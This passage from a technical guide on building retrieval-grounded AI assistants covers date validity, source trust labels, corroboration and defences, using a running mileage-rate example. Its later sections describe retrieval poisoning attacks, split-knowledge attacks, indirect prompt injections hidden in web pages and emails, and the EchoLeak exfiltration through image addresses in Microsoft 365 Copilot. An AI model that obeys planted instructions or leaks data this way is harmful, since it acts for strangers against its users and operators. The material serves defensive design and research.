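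Retroactive changes are harder. Suppose that on 20 March the tax authority lowers its rate to 0.61, backdated to 1 March. An answer of 0.62 given on 10 March was correct on the evidence then available, but on 25 March the correct answer for the same trip is 0.61. To judge the earlier answer fairly, an auditor has to exclude evidence that didn't exist yet. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule during retrieval, accepting a document only if it entered the database before the question was asked. A service therefore needs to store both the period when a fact holds and the date it recorded the fact.

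An outdated fact can also become true again, a problem that *When Old Facts Return* (2026) studies in systems with long-term memory. If version 5 restores the cap of 0.58, a service that has marked the figure itself as obsolete may reject the correct policy. Marking only version 3 as obsolete is safer.

### How old is too old?

How old a passage can acceptably be depends on how often the answer changes. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) divide questions by whether their answers almost never change, change over several years, or change within a year. *Chronofy* (2026) estimated the best decay rate for several subjects and got 0 for stable medical diagnoses, meaning that age should not count, and 10 for political events. Simply preferring the newest passage did worse than using a learned rate in every experiment.

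How recent the evidence should be also depends on the period the question covers. If the employee asks about a trip last November, the best evidence may be a page from last year, and any preference for recent pages makes that page harder to find. If she asks for this year's rate, a cutoff of 1 January this year is better than any limit set in days.

A service that stores search results must also decide whether a stored result is still good enough to reuse. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) proposes estimating the probability that it is, based on the type of question, how quickly the subject changes and the details of the query. The system reuses the result only if the risk is within a set limit. This is more work than giving every result on a subject the same expiry time, but it could let a service keep the history of the mileage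 rate for months and check the current rate every day.

### When the date is unknown

When a passage has no date, a grounding service should first look for one in the surrounding text, then fetch the page from the publisher in case its copy is old. It can also search for a dated source that states the same fact. Discarding every undated passage would lose a lot of good evidence, but treating them all as current would let in outdated information, such as old rates.

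If none of this works, the service should record the date as unknown. For a question about the boiling point of water, that hardly matters. For a mileage rate, the service can use the undated passage to decide where to look, but the passage shouldn't be the only evidence for the answer. If the service finds nothing better, the answer should include a warning that the rate may be out of date.

Nam and colleagues use a less cautious method. They count how many days the date in the question falls outside a passage's period of validity, with 0 for any date inside it. If the passage has no stated period, they use the date it entered the database. If the blog post entered on 5 March, it counts as only two days from the trip, almost as good as the tax authority's page at 0. Other parts of the formula favour recently added documents, so with some settings the blog post could rank first. This fallback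 is reasonable for ranking passages, but the service still needs to apply the validity test afterwards.

### Freshness filters

Search vendors let developers limit results by age. You.com's *What Is a Grounding API?* (2026) describes a setting that accepts a day, week, month, year or exact range of dates. You.com advises developers to choose the limit to suit the type of question, such as the past hour for share prices, the past day for a rule announced that morning, and perhaps the past year for a programming language's standard library.

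The sample code on the same page uses a week by default. If the filter goes by the dates on the pages, a search on 10 March limited to the past week or month would keep the blog post and exclude the tax authority's page. A limit of a year would keep both, and a range from 1 January to 3 March would keep only the tax authority's page, which is the right one. But the developer would need to know when the rate last changed to choose that range.

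You.com doesn't specify there which of a page's dates the filter uses. It also claims that live search "eliminates index staleness by design". Live search avoids the delay of a customer's own nightly index, but the page it finds can still be out of date. A request to the blog now would return 0.60.

Freshness filters are most useful for news, where old pages are usually wrong. For rates, laws and policies, it is better to search with a wide filter or none, and then apply the validity test.

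### What outdated passages do to answers

Vu and colleagues showed how much search could help a model with an old training cutoff. They wrote 500 test questions, some with false premises. In April 2023 they compared GPT-4 alone with GPT-4 given Google results. The prompt listed each result with its source and date, from oldest to newest. Human graders accepted an answer only if everything in it was correct and current. With the search results, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 75.6%, and on questions whose answers change within a year it rose from 12.0% to 59.2%.

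Almost all of the improvement came from having search results at all, and the dates contributed little. GPT-4 still scored 74.0% with only the text of the results, in the search engine's order.

Unlike that experiment, *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of an outdated passage. Software compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find sentences in which a fact had changed, and a language model turned each change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. This produced 96,124 questions, and the researchers used 10,000 of them for testing. A model scored 1 for a correct answer, 0 for saying it didn't know and −1 for a wrong answer.

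The researchers gave the models the current date and the date each document was last modified, and told them to prefer the latest information. In the comparison below, every model received the current passage and two irrelevant ones. The last three columns add one outdated passage and vary the order.

| Model | No outdated passage | Most relevant first | Newest first | Oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
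| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 66.2 | 78.6 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 49.1 | 44.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.1 | 33.8 | 4.9 | 48.3 |

A single outdated passage lowered Llama 70B's score by more than 22 points when the most relevant passage came first, and raised its share of wrong answers from 4.3% to 14.6%. Irrelevant passages did almost no harm by comparison, and the model still scored 88.0 with one current passage and six irrelevant ones. Putting the newest passage first helped Llama 70B but badly hurt Qwen's performance, so a developer who changes models should test the passage order again.

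Ouyang and colleagues also tested a decay function in their search engine. Without it, the top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. The function reduced the outdated figure to 50%, but it also reduced the current figure to 70%.

These were fairly small models from 2024, and newer ones probably handle dates better. The outdated passages were also earlier versions of the same articles, so they were unusually hard to tell apart from the current ones. The test is therefore more like searching a company index that contains versions 3 and 4 of a travel policy than searching the web.

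Models can also give dates too much weight. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to rank passages with invented publication dates. In pairs of equally relevant passages, they gave the passage the model had preferred a date of 1980 and the other a date of 2025. Llama 3 8B then switched its preference in 25% of pairs, and Qwen 2.5 72B in 9%. The test may exaggerate the effect, because the preferred passage always got the old date, so a switch for any reason counted as a preference for the new date. The result is still a reason not to show a reranker the blog's date of 5 March without also showing that the date is not evidence about the rate.

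### Searching by period of validity

Versions of a policy are hard for ordinary search to tell apart because their text is nearly identical. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that VersionRAG, a system that tracks how documents change, answered 90% of questions about versioned documents correctly, compared with 58% for plain retrieval. *VersionRAG* (2025) distinguishes questions about the content of one version, such as the cap in version 4, from questions about which versions exist and what changed between them.

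Nam and colleagues tested their method on 12,000 questions in Korean about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. A language model wrote the questions and the documents. The documents came in several versions that shared most of their text. The researchers scored the results with nDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right documents are nearer the top of the first five results.

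| Method | Keyword search (BM25) | Embedding search (BGE-M3) |
|---|---|---|
| No use of dates | 0.209 | 0.178 |
| Date added to the query | 0.149 | 0.135 |
| Documents outside their period removed | 0.168 | 0.139 |
| TimelyRAG | 0.282 | 0.233 |
| Removal using the correct dates | 0.332 | 0.277 |

TimelyRAG reorders the results by combining similarity with closeness to the period of validity, and gives dates more weight when the question mentions a date. This added less than three milliseconds per query. However, all the scores are low, and it is unclear how well the method would work on real documents.

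Surprisingly, removing documents outside their period worked less well than ignoring dates, probably because the rules often got the period wrong and deleted the right document. Some questions also concerned people who could still follow an older rule. When the researchers supplied the correct dates, removal beat every other method. A strict validity test therefore depends on accurate dates. A company can trust it for its own travel policy, where the finance department enters the start date of each version. When software has extracted the dates from web pages, moving doubtful passages down the list is probably better than deleting them.

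Reordering the retrieved passages can't help if the right one isn't among them. Grofsky searched 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities for the newest item on each of five topics. For only one topic was the newest item among the 50 most similar descriptions, so sorting those 50 by date found only that one. Applying the decay score to the whole collection found three of the five but made the top ten results less relevant. Five topics are too few to establish a success rate. In a second collection, of computer logons, the default settings found nothing, but a shorter half-life with more weight on recency worked, so each collection would need its own settings.

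## Trust in outside content before and after verification

A passage can pass the validity test and still be false. Suppose a visitor writes on the forum page, "The official rate has been 0.70 since 1 January." This claim has a start date and no known end, so it covers a trip on 3 March, as does the tax authority's rate of 0.64. To choose between them, the service must also decide how far to trust each passage, which it records in the trust label.

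The usual rule is that outside content starts with a low trust label and keeps it until it passes a named check. Outside content means any text whose author doesn't answer to the organisation, even if the organisation holds a copy.

### Why outside content starts low

Anyone can publish online, since a forum account is free and a website costs little. Search engines rank passages largely by how well they match the question, so a passage's appearance in the results doesn't mean anyone has checked it. A list of approved sources reduces the problem, but comments, expired domains and copied figures can still get through.

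The argument also assumes that a model can't reliably tell good evidence from bad by reading it. Wan, Wallace and Klein tested this in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), using disputed yes-or-no questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave each model one web paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and counted a paragraph as winning when the model's answer agreed with it. Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding a sentence that named the question the page was about made a paragraph win much more often, while adding scientific references made no difference or made it win slightly less often. The models also rated how convincing each paragraph was, but these ratings were only weakly related to which paragraphs won.

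Those models date from 2023, and newer ones probably judge better. The researchers also left out web addresses and dates, so the models had only the wording to go on. But any model has the same problem when a service passes on unlabelled text. The wording gives it no reason to prefer "the rate is 0.60" over "the rate is 0.64", since both are equally clear and relevant.

In the last step, false passages change the model's answers, as Ouyang and colleagues showed in their test of outdated passages. Wan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models mostly accepted retrieved text that contradicted their training. A grounding service depends on this, since otherwise the model would ignore the new mileage rate.

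These premises show that the service shouldn't leave the judgement to the model. They support starting labels low only if wrongly trusting a passage does more harm than wrongly doubting one. It does for the mileage claim, because doubting the tax authority's page only means one more lookup, while trusting the blog means the employee is underpaid and nobody notices. For a question about where to have lunch near a client's office, the two mistakes do about equal harm, and checking may not be worth the trouble.

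Under this rule, the model can still use good evidence from a source with a low label, because the label limits how the model uses a passage without removing it. Most people who write about mileage rates are honest, and a retired accountant's website may explain the rules better than the tax authority does. The model can use the accountant's page to find the official one, or quote it and name the accountant. A service that drops everything with a low label is open to the objection that it discards good evidence. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which deals with AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, similarly argues that treating the whole screen as untrusted would keep the agent safe but make it useless. The paper's method therefore distinguishes text written by ordinary users from text that the site's operator controls.

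Another objection is that internal records can be wrong too, as with version 3 of the travel policy or a spreadsheet with a typing error. This is a good reason not to treat "internal" as a check. The current policy deserves a high label because the finance department approved it, not because it is on the company's server, and a draft in the same folder should start low. The rule works better if every passage starts low and the operator raises the labels of whole classes of documents by naming the check they have passed, even though outsiders have more opportunity to deceive the company and less to lose.

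### Believing a passage and acting on it

A trust label can limit which claims a model accepts from a passage and which actions it takes because of them. Suppose the employee gets an email saying that Norvik Tools, the manufacturer she visited, has moved. The assistant can tell her, "An email from Norvik Tools gives a new address," but it shouldn't change the address in the customer database, because anyone could have written the email.

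Being believable is different from having authority, and a single "trusted" label would confuse the two. The tax authority is the best source for the official rate, but nothing on its website can authorise the company to pay a claim. If the employee asks about a trip on 3 March when she drove on 4 March, she is wrong about the date but still entitled to request the search.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) builds a system around this distinction. A less trusted source may add to an answer but may not override a more trusted one, and code outside the model decides whether any action goes ahead. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for judging AI advice to industrial plants. Doubtful evidence can reduce a model's authority, but the model can't gain authority by claiming to need it. The benchmark also accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate"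 as proper actions, so by that standard an assistant that asks the finance department about a doubtful rate hasn't failed.

### Where labels come from and how they spread

Most of the theory comes from computer security in the 1970s. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, assigns an integrity level to every program and file. A file's level reflects how much damage someone could do by tampering with it. Integrity is separate from secrecy. For example, the report describes a database of interstate transport routes that many people may read but few should be able to change, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. The tax authority's page is likewise public but has to be right.

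Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, a program's trust level falls when it reads something less trustworthy. If a program at level s reads a file at level o, its level becomes min(s, o), and from then on it can change only files at or below that level. Biba proved that if information can pass from one file to another through any chain of programs, the last file's level can't be higher than the first's. Copying a claim, even repeatedly, therefore can't raise its trust level.

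A grounding service can apply the same rule to any text y that a model writes:

label(y) = min(label(x₁), …, label(xₙ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are all the texts in the model's context window. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which uses a low-water-mark policy for AI agents, describes an integrity label as the answer to "what sources influenced this data?"

The service sets the first labels from its own record of each passage's address, author and route, before the model reads the text. As Misra and colleagues put it, source trust is "a provenance property rather than a natural-language property". Some common scoring methods conflict with this principle. RAND's short guide *Data Provenance*, for example, lists topical match among the signals for scoring a document's trustworthiness. But the blog post matches the mileage question perfectly, and the models in Wan's experiment overvalued relevance.

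A passage can also affect an answer without contributing any words to it. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) calls this an implicit flow. Her example is the instruction "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b was not 0 beforehand, anyone who sees b afterwards can tell whether a was 0, although the program never copied a into b. Denning was concerned with secrecy, but implicit flows also affect trust. Suppose someone writes on the forum page that the company has abolished its cap, and the model therefore ignores the cap and answers 0.64, citing only the tax authority. The citation is accurate, but the forum page caused the error, so the minimum has to include everything the model read, not only what it quoted. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also notes that a system can become unsafe through influence and not only through content.

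The 1977 report also describes two alternatives. A strict policy forbids a program from reading anything below its own level, which for a grounding service would mean no web search. A looser "ring" policy lets a program read anything without losing its level, and relies on the program to check what it reads. A service that puts unlabelled passages in the context window with no other safeguard is in effect using the ring policy, because it relies on the language model to check them.

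### A summary, an email and a wiki page

Suppose the assistant summarises five web pages about mileage, including the blog post, and saves the summary in the company's knowledge base. Because it appears under the company's name, a reader might take it for an internal guide. Under the minimum rule, the summary takes the lowest label of the five pages. *SPA* (2026), a security design for AI agents with long-term memory, likewise treats a summary of a low-integrity email as low-integrity, so a model can't "launder" an attacker's text. Comparing the summary with its sources doesn't raise its label, because a faithful summary of the blog post still contains the wrong rate.

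Suppose a car-leasing firm emails the employee that her company pays 0.70 per kilometre. The email is in her private mailbox and she is allowed to read it, so it passes permission trimming. That doesn't make it trustworthy, because trust depends on who wrote it. A service that gave everything in company mailboxes a high label would let anyone who knew her address add evidence to her private search results. Email threads make labelling harder because a colleague's reply may quote the firm's whole message. The service should label each part by its author where it can, and otherwise give the whole thread the lowest label.

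The company wiki is the hardest case. On 6 March a colleague copies the 0.60 from the blog into a wiki page without a link. The figure should keep the blog's label under the minimum rule, but the only record shows that an employee edited an internal page, not where she got the figure. If internal pages rank above the web, the assistant will use 0.60 instead of the tax authority's 0.64. If someone then pastes the assistant's answer into another wiki page, the company will have two internal sources for 0.60, which is last year's rate.

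No rule about labels can fully solve this, because software can't observe all the copying people do. The operator can ask for a link with every outside figure and give wiki pages a label that means "an employee wrote this and nobody has checked it", ranked well below the label for approved policies. The service can also be set up to exclude its own earlier answers as evidence. These measures would keep the wiki's 0.60 from overriding the tax authority's figure, though the 0.60 would still turn up in searches.

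### When every label sinks

The minimum rule has a drawback. In the version where files lose their level too, careless use eventually leaves every program and file at the lowest level that anyone has touched, as the 1977 report acknowledges. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses the modern form as "label explosion". In the mileage case, if the context window holds all four items from the search, every answer gets the forum page's label, even the correct answer of 0.62, and the label can no longer be used to tell answers apart.

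The service can't fix this afterwards by searching the answer for words from the forum page. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) notes that models routinely paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, so older methods of tracking data through a program can't be applied directly. It works better to generate the answer again from fewer passages. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds which inputs influenced a response and repeats the request with only those. The new response is about as useful as the original and can have a higher label.

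For the mileage question, the service would drop the blog and forum pages and keep the tax authority's page and the policy. Choosing by the origin and dates in the evidence packets is safer than having a model choose after reading all four sources, because the forum page may influence the model's choice, which is another implicit flow.

A less obvious problem arises when labels depend on the subject, as they should. Biba's levels have two parts, a rank and a set of subject areas such as logistics or budget control. When a program combines files, it keeps the lower rank and only the subjects they share. Applied to the mileage answer, this gives:

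| Text | Rank | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority's page | High | Tax rates |
| Travel policy | High | Company rules |
| Answer: 0.62 | High | None |

The answer is correct and comes from two excellent sources, but there is no subject on which anyone may rely on it. The service can avoid this by keeping a separate label for each claim in the answer. The 0.64 figure keeps the tax authority's label, and the 0.62 cap keeps the policy's label. A short program then takes the lower of the two. The finance department has approved this program for mileage payments, and that approval is a named check, so the result can properly have its own label.

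The 1977 report includes a version of the policy that blocks nothing and only records a "current corruption level" for each file, meaning the lowest level of information that could have affected it. A company that isn't ready to restrict its assistant's answers could run this version for a month to learn how many of them depend on unchecked pages.

### What each check entitles a passage to

"Verified" is a poor label because it doesn't tell the model or the reader what anyone verified. Each of these checks permits something different:

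| Check | What it establishes | What the model may then do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The named publisher released the text | Attribute the claim to that publisher | The publisher is mistaken |
| Unchanged text | The text matches an earlier recorded version | Reuse the results of earlier checks on that version | The earlier version was wrong or has expired |
| Corroboration | Independent sources agree | State the claim with suitable confidence | The sources share a hidden origin |
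| Official record | The claim matches the record that settles the matter | State it as fact for the period the record covers | The comparison used the wrong row or date |
| Human approval | A named person read the text and accepted it | Use it for the purpose that person approved | The reviewer was careless or lacked the knowledge |

Checking the origin of the blog post, for example, justifies writing "according to this blog, the rate is 0.60" but not "the rate is 0.60". Origin is much stronger evidence for official rates. Because the tax authority sets the rate, showing that its current page is authentic comes close to showing that the figure is right. The same is true of the finance department and the cap. But a tax authority's opinion about fuel consumption could be wrong like anyone else's.

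The check also has to be independent of the passage. In Shkolnikov's design, raising a label requires a separate token of authority that the text can't forge. If a model could raise a page's label because the page seemed convincing, the page's text would influence its own label. A model can still find the official record, and ordinary software can then compare the record's figure with the one in the passage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature from a known maintainer might also justify a less restrictive label.

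The reliability of human approval depends heavily on the person who gives it. In the 1977 report, integrity means consistent adherence to a standard and implies nothing about the standard's quality. If a manager approves 40 wiki pages in five minutes, all 40 pass the check, although the manager probably didn't read them carefully. An approval should therefore record who gave it, what it covers and when it expires, so that others can later trust it less if they have reason to.

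Finally, success in one check shouldn't make up for failure in another. Misra and colleagues apply this rule to proposed actions in a plant, where an action that fails any safety gate gets no overall score. The same rule suits evidence. If a page is presented as the tax authority's but fails the origin check, finding the same figure in ten newspapers doesn't show that the page came from the tax authority. The newspapers may be evidence for the figure, but the service should judge them separately.

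### Three reports or one report three times

Agreement between sources is often the only check available. Suppose the employee took a longer route on 3 March and claims the usual road was closed. There is no official record of a closure, but three local websites report one.

How much their agreement is worth depends on whether the reports are independent. Suppose that before reading anything, the company thinks a closure is as likely as not, and that each website is right 80% of the time. A report of a closure is then four times as likely if the road was closed as if it was open (0.8 against 0.2). Each independent report multiplies the odds by four:

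odds after n reports = odds before × 4ⁿ

Three independent reports give odds of 64 to 1 that the claim is true, a probability of 98.5%. If two of the websites copied the third, their reports add no evidence, because they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. The odds then stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, as with a single report. The chance of error is 20% instead of 1.5%, although the reader sees the same three pages in both cases.

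Usually nobody knows whether the sources copied each other. The last column of this table assumes a 10% chance that every report after the first is a copy:

| Reports that agree | All independent | All copies of one | 10% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 80% | 95.2% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 80% | 89.8% |

Under this assumption, ten agreeing reports are weaker evidence than three. Ten independent websites that are each right 80% of the time would all be right only about 11% of the time, so perfect agreement among them suggests copying. A service that only counts agreeing pages would treat this agreement as stronger evidence when it should treat it as weaker.

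Sources can also share an error without copying. Hundreds of people may each have looked up the official mileage rate last year and correctly written down 0.60, but by March the rate has changed and all their notes are wrong. Corroboration therefore needs sources that could have been wrong independently of each other, and the validity test should come before it.

The starting probability matters as well. If a claim is surprising enough to have a 10% probability before anyone reads the reports, three independent reports raise that probability only to 88%.

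The service can group pages that link to the same source or share unusual wording, and count each group once. This catches reprinted press releases but may miss a rewritten article. When it is unclear whether pages are independent, counting them as one report is the cautious choice. For the mileage rate, checking the official record is better than counting pages.

### How models settle conflicts

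A model that receives conflicting passages weighs them in some way even if nobody tells it how. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured this in 13 open models. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, so that the models couldn't use their training. They then attributed the two versions to invented sources, such as a civil registry or a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505. For each pair they calculated

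preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

where P(A) is the probability that the model chooses version A. A positive result means that A's source helped it more than the other source helped B. Each pair appeared in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position.

The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This ranking is sensible and better than judging by wording alone. But the sources were only names, which the models had no way to check. If a fake page has "Tax authority" at the top and the service adds no label of its own, a model with these preferences will probably favour the fake page too.

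Repetition could also reverse the ranking, with models switching to a less credible source's claim when it appeared more than once. Repetition alone added no evidence, so by the arithmetic above it should have had no effect. Schuster and colleagues reduced this bias by up to 79.2% with further training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Few operators can retrain their model, but most can remove duplicates before the model reads them.

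Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict what it will do. Researchers asked 13 models directly about 15 kinds of contrast between sources, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference had the same direction as the model's behaviour but was significantly stronger, and in 38 it had the opposite direction.

Most of the models also rarely chose "Can't be answered", even when they had no basis for picking another option. Llama 3.1 8B gave it an average probability of 1.5% when no sources were named, though Qwen 2.5 32B gave it 59.4%. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that conflicting evidence tended to lower models' stated confidence, but not by a statistically significant amount. So a model may sound almost as sure of a figure such as 0.62 after reading a page that contradicts it.

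Explicit labels seem to help. Shkolnikov's system ranked the operator's instructions first, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and the web. It reduced the less trusted inputs to plain facts, marked each with its rank, and told the model the order. In 40 conflicts between sources, a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters followed the more trusted source every time, compared with 52% when all the text was in one unlabelled prompt. It also credited facts from the web to their source in 92% of 25 cases. The unlabelled version never did, but it had no record of the sources, so that comparison overstates the system's advantage. When Shkolnikov planted false facts, the model resisted 82% of them, up from 67%, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

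The mileage question shows a weakness in this ranking. A wiki page that repeats 0.60 is a retrieved document, while the tax authority's page is on the web, so following the order strictly would give the wrong answer every time. Shkolnikov's design lets an operator define more ranks, but no single order works for every question, because the tax authority should rank higher on tax rates and the company on its own cap.

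When two passages conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher label on that subject, and mention the other if a reader might come across it. An answer such as "The official rate is 0.64; the company wiki still shows last year's 0.60" is more useful than the figure alone, because someone may then correct the wiki. If the labels are equal, the model should give both claims with their sources and leave the question open.

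### Retrieval poisoning

The false passages discussed so far were honest mistakes. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants false content where a grounding service will find it. The planted passage has to match the question well enough for the search to return it, and it has to lead the model to the answer the attacker wants. It doesn't need to contain any instructions to the model.

PoisonedRAG (Zou et al., 2025) is a well-known attack of this type. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reran it on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions need facts from several documents. The system retrieved five passages per question, and Llama 3 8B answered. With five planted passages and no defence, the attacker's answer appeared in 96 of the 100 responses, and with one planted passage it appeared in 60.

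RobustRAG, an early defence, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. One planted passage can corrupt only one answer, so the others can outvote it. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes RobustRAG as a certified defence, meaning it has a proof for attacks within stated limits. But in the mileage example, no single passage gives the full answer, so the vote would be between incomplete answers. From the tax authority's page alone, the model would answer 0.64.

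Dahal and Xiong tested three defences: KeywordAgg, which is a version of this method; TrustRAG, a filter that tries to remove planted passages and resolve conflicts; and a prompt telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence. A second model judged whether each answer endorsed the planted claim. With one planted passage, TrustRAG reduced endorsements from 35 to 11 on HotpotQA, and from 42 to 7 on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. KeywordAgg reduced endorsements on Natural Questions to 20.

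The cautionary prompt made things worse, raising endorsements to 61 on HotpotQA and 55 on Natural Questions. It isn't clear why, and a larger model might respond differently. Such a prompt is the easiest defence to add and probably a common one, so operators should test it before relying on it.

Several planted passages were much harder to handle than one. With five, the model endorsed the planted claim on 71% of HotpotQA questions under KeywordAgg and 10% under the filter, counting only questions on which the judge reached a clear verdict for both defences. Voting can't help when most of the passages are planted. A detector based on retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage but none with five, presumably because it looked for unusual passages and the planted ones had become the majority. An attacker who can plant one page can often plant several, so tests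 with a single planted passage are likely to overstate how safe a system is.

The measured benefit of a filter also depends on how researchers count successful attacks. Many studies count an attack as successful if the planted answer appears anywhere in the response. By that measure, the filter had no net effect on HotpotQA with one planted passage, because it removed the planted answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 and found that the filter had prevented 16 attacks, while only 6 of the 20 new failures were real. In the other 14, the model mentioned the planted claim to question it. An answer that warns the employee about the old figure of 0.60 would also count as a failure under this measure.

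Other defences act earlier. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that combining keyword and embedding search makes poisoning considerably harder, because a planted passage has to rank well in both. Attacks designed for the combination still succeeded 20–44% of the time. *RAGPart & RAGMask* includes a method that averages the vectors of a document's fragments, which can dilute a planted fragment until the search no longer returns the document. *GuardRAG* (2026) proposes a filter between retrieval and generation that needs no training or extra calls to a language model, so adding it to an existing service would take little computation.

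These experiments place false passages directly in the collection. On the open web, an attacker also needs a search provider to index the page and rank it highly, which is harder. But Schuster and colleagues cite a 2024 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, as a real-world case of models' vulnerability to disinformation. Private collections may be easier targets in one respect, since anyone can send an email to an employee whose mailbox the service searches.

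Dahal and Xiong also describe a subtler attack called split knowledge, in which the model reaches a false answer only by combining a planted passage with a genuine one. For example, a planted page might claim that the company's cap doesn't apply to client visits. Combined with the tax authority's correct rate, this leads to an answer of 0.64. A filter for false mileage rates would miss this, because 0.64 is the official rate. To test for such attacks, they run the model with both passages, with each one alone and with neither, and check whether the false answer appears only when both are present. Labels that depend on the subject offer some protection, because an outside page doesn't count as evidence about the company's own rules, however well it matches the question.

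## Instructions hidden in retrieved text

The forum page in the mileage example gives no rate, so comparing rates or dates won't expose it. Suppose its sentence addressed to AI systems is an instruction to recommend a certain expenses app, with a link, in any answer about mileage. An assistant that answers 0.62 and then recommends the app gives the right figure but also does something neither the employee nor her company asked for.

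An indirect prompt injection is text in retrieved material that a model obeys as if its user or operator had written it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had mostly studied people typing malicious text into their own conversations with a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead put the text on a web page or in an email and wait for a search to retrieve it. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and instructions on that page affected its behaviour even when the user could not see them.

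### False content and injected instructions

An injected instruction can do more damage than a false statement. The visitor's comment that the official rate is 0.70 may lead to a wrong figure, but only in answers about mileage, and anyone can find the error by looking up the rate. An injected instruction can affect anything the assistant is able to do, and fact-checking doesn't catch it because an instruction is neither true nor false. If the assistant has a tool for sending mail, an instruction in text retrieved for a mileage question could make it send the employee's emails to a stranger.

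A hidden instruction can cause the same error as a false statement. An instruction to leave out the company's cap leads to the wrong answer of 0.64, and so does a false statement that the company has abolished the cap. Better evidence about the cap would correct the false statement, but to resist the instruction, the model has to treat it as something a stranger wrote and not as an order.

An injection can happen without an attacker. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes accidental injections, in which a model acts on text meant for a human reader. If the tax authority's page ends with "Email the completed form to your employer", an assistant with access to email might send the form.

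A model also cannot ignore every instruction it retrieves. The travel policy may require employees to round distances to the nearest kilometre, and an assistant that calculates a payment should do so. It should follow the policy because the company has given the policy, but not the forum page, authority over mileage payments.

### Why a model obeys a web page

Before the model runs, the application joins the operator's instructions, the employee's question and the evidence packets into one sequence of tokens, which is the model's only input. Conventional software, by contrast, can keep commands and data apart. A database program can send its command and a customer's name separately, so a name that looks like a command does no harm.

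Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, trace the problem to attention, the operation that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. For tokens i and j, the model computes

score = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where q and k are vectors computed from the two tokens in their context, and d is the length of those vectors. The formula has no term for who wrote token j. Applications usually add markers to show where the user's question ends and the retrieved text begins, but those markers are tokens too. Training teaches the model to take account of them, but nothing forces it to. The same is true of a trust label in an evidence packet, unless some software outside the model enforces it.

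### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail and files. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant, and she doesn't have to open it. When she later asks Copilot about a related subject, the search retrieves the email along with the company's own documents. The instructions lead the model to put private information into the address of an image in its answer. Her computer automatically requests the image, which sends the information out of the company.

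Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Security published it, and said it knew of no affected customers. Permission trimming could not have prevented the leak, because the employee was allowed to read all the documents. The attack required an outsider's text and private data in the same context window, and a way to send data out. A grounding service that searches both mail and company files creates the first condition every day, so the ways data can be sent out deserve particular attention.

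### Marking retrieved text

One of the easiest defences to add is marking retrieved text so that the model can recognise it. Hines and colleagues call this spotlighting. The application changes the text before the model reads it, and uses the operator's instructions to explain the change and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

They tested it on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to ignore the task and reply with a single keyword. This table shows how often GPT-3.5-Turbo obeyed when its task was to summarise the document:

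| Marking | What "0.64 per kilometre" becomes | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 per kilometre | 50–60% |
| Symbols at the start and end | <<0.64 per kilometre>> | About half as many |
| A symbol in place of every space | 0.64^per^kilometre | 3.1% |
| Encoding in base64 | MC42NCBwZXIga2lsb21ldHJl | 0.0% |

Telling GPT-3.5-Turbo to ignore instructions in the document, without marking the text, had almost no effect. Marking the start and end of the text with symbols is also easy to defeat, because an attacker who learns the symbols can include them in the document.

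Replacing the spaces didn't reduce accuracy on any of the four language tests that Hines and colleagues tried. Encoding the text reduced accuracy for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which sometimes decoded it incorrectly, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well. One wrongly decoded digit in a mileage rate would be worse than an unwanted advertisement. Marking also changes the text the model receives, so an evidence packet has to record which marking the service applied, or later comparisons with the original passage will fail.

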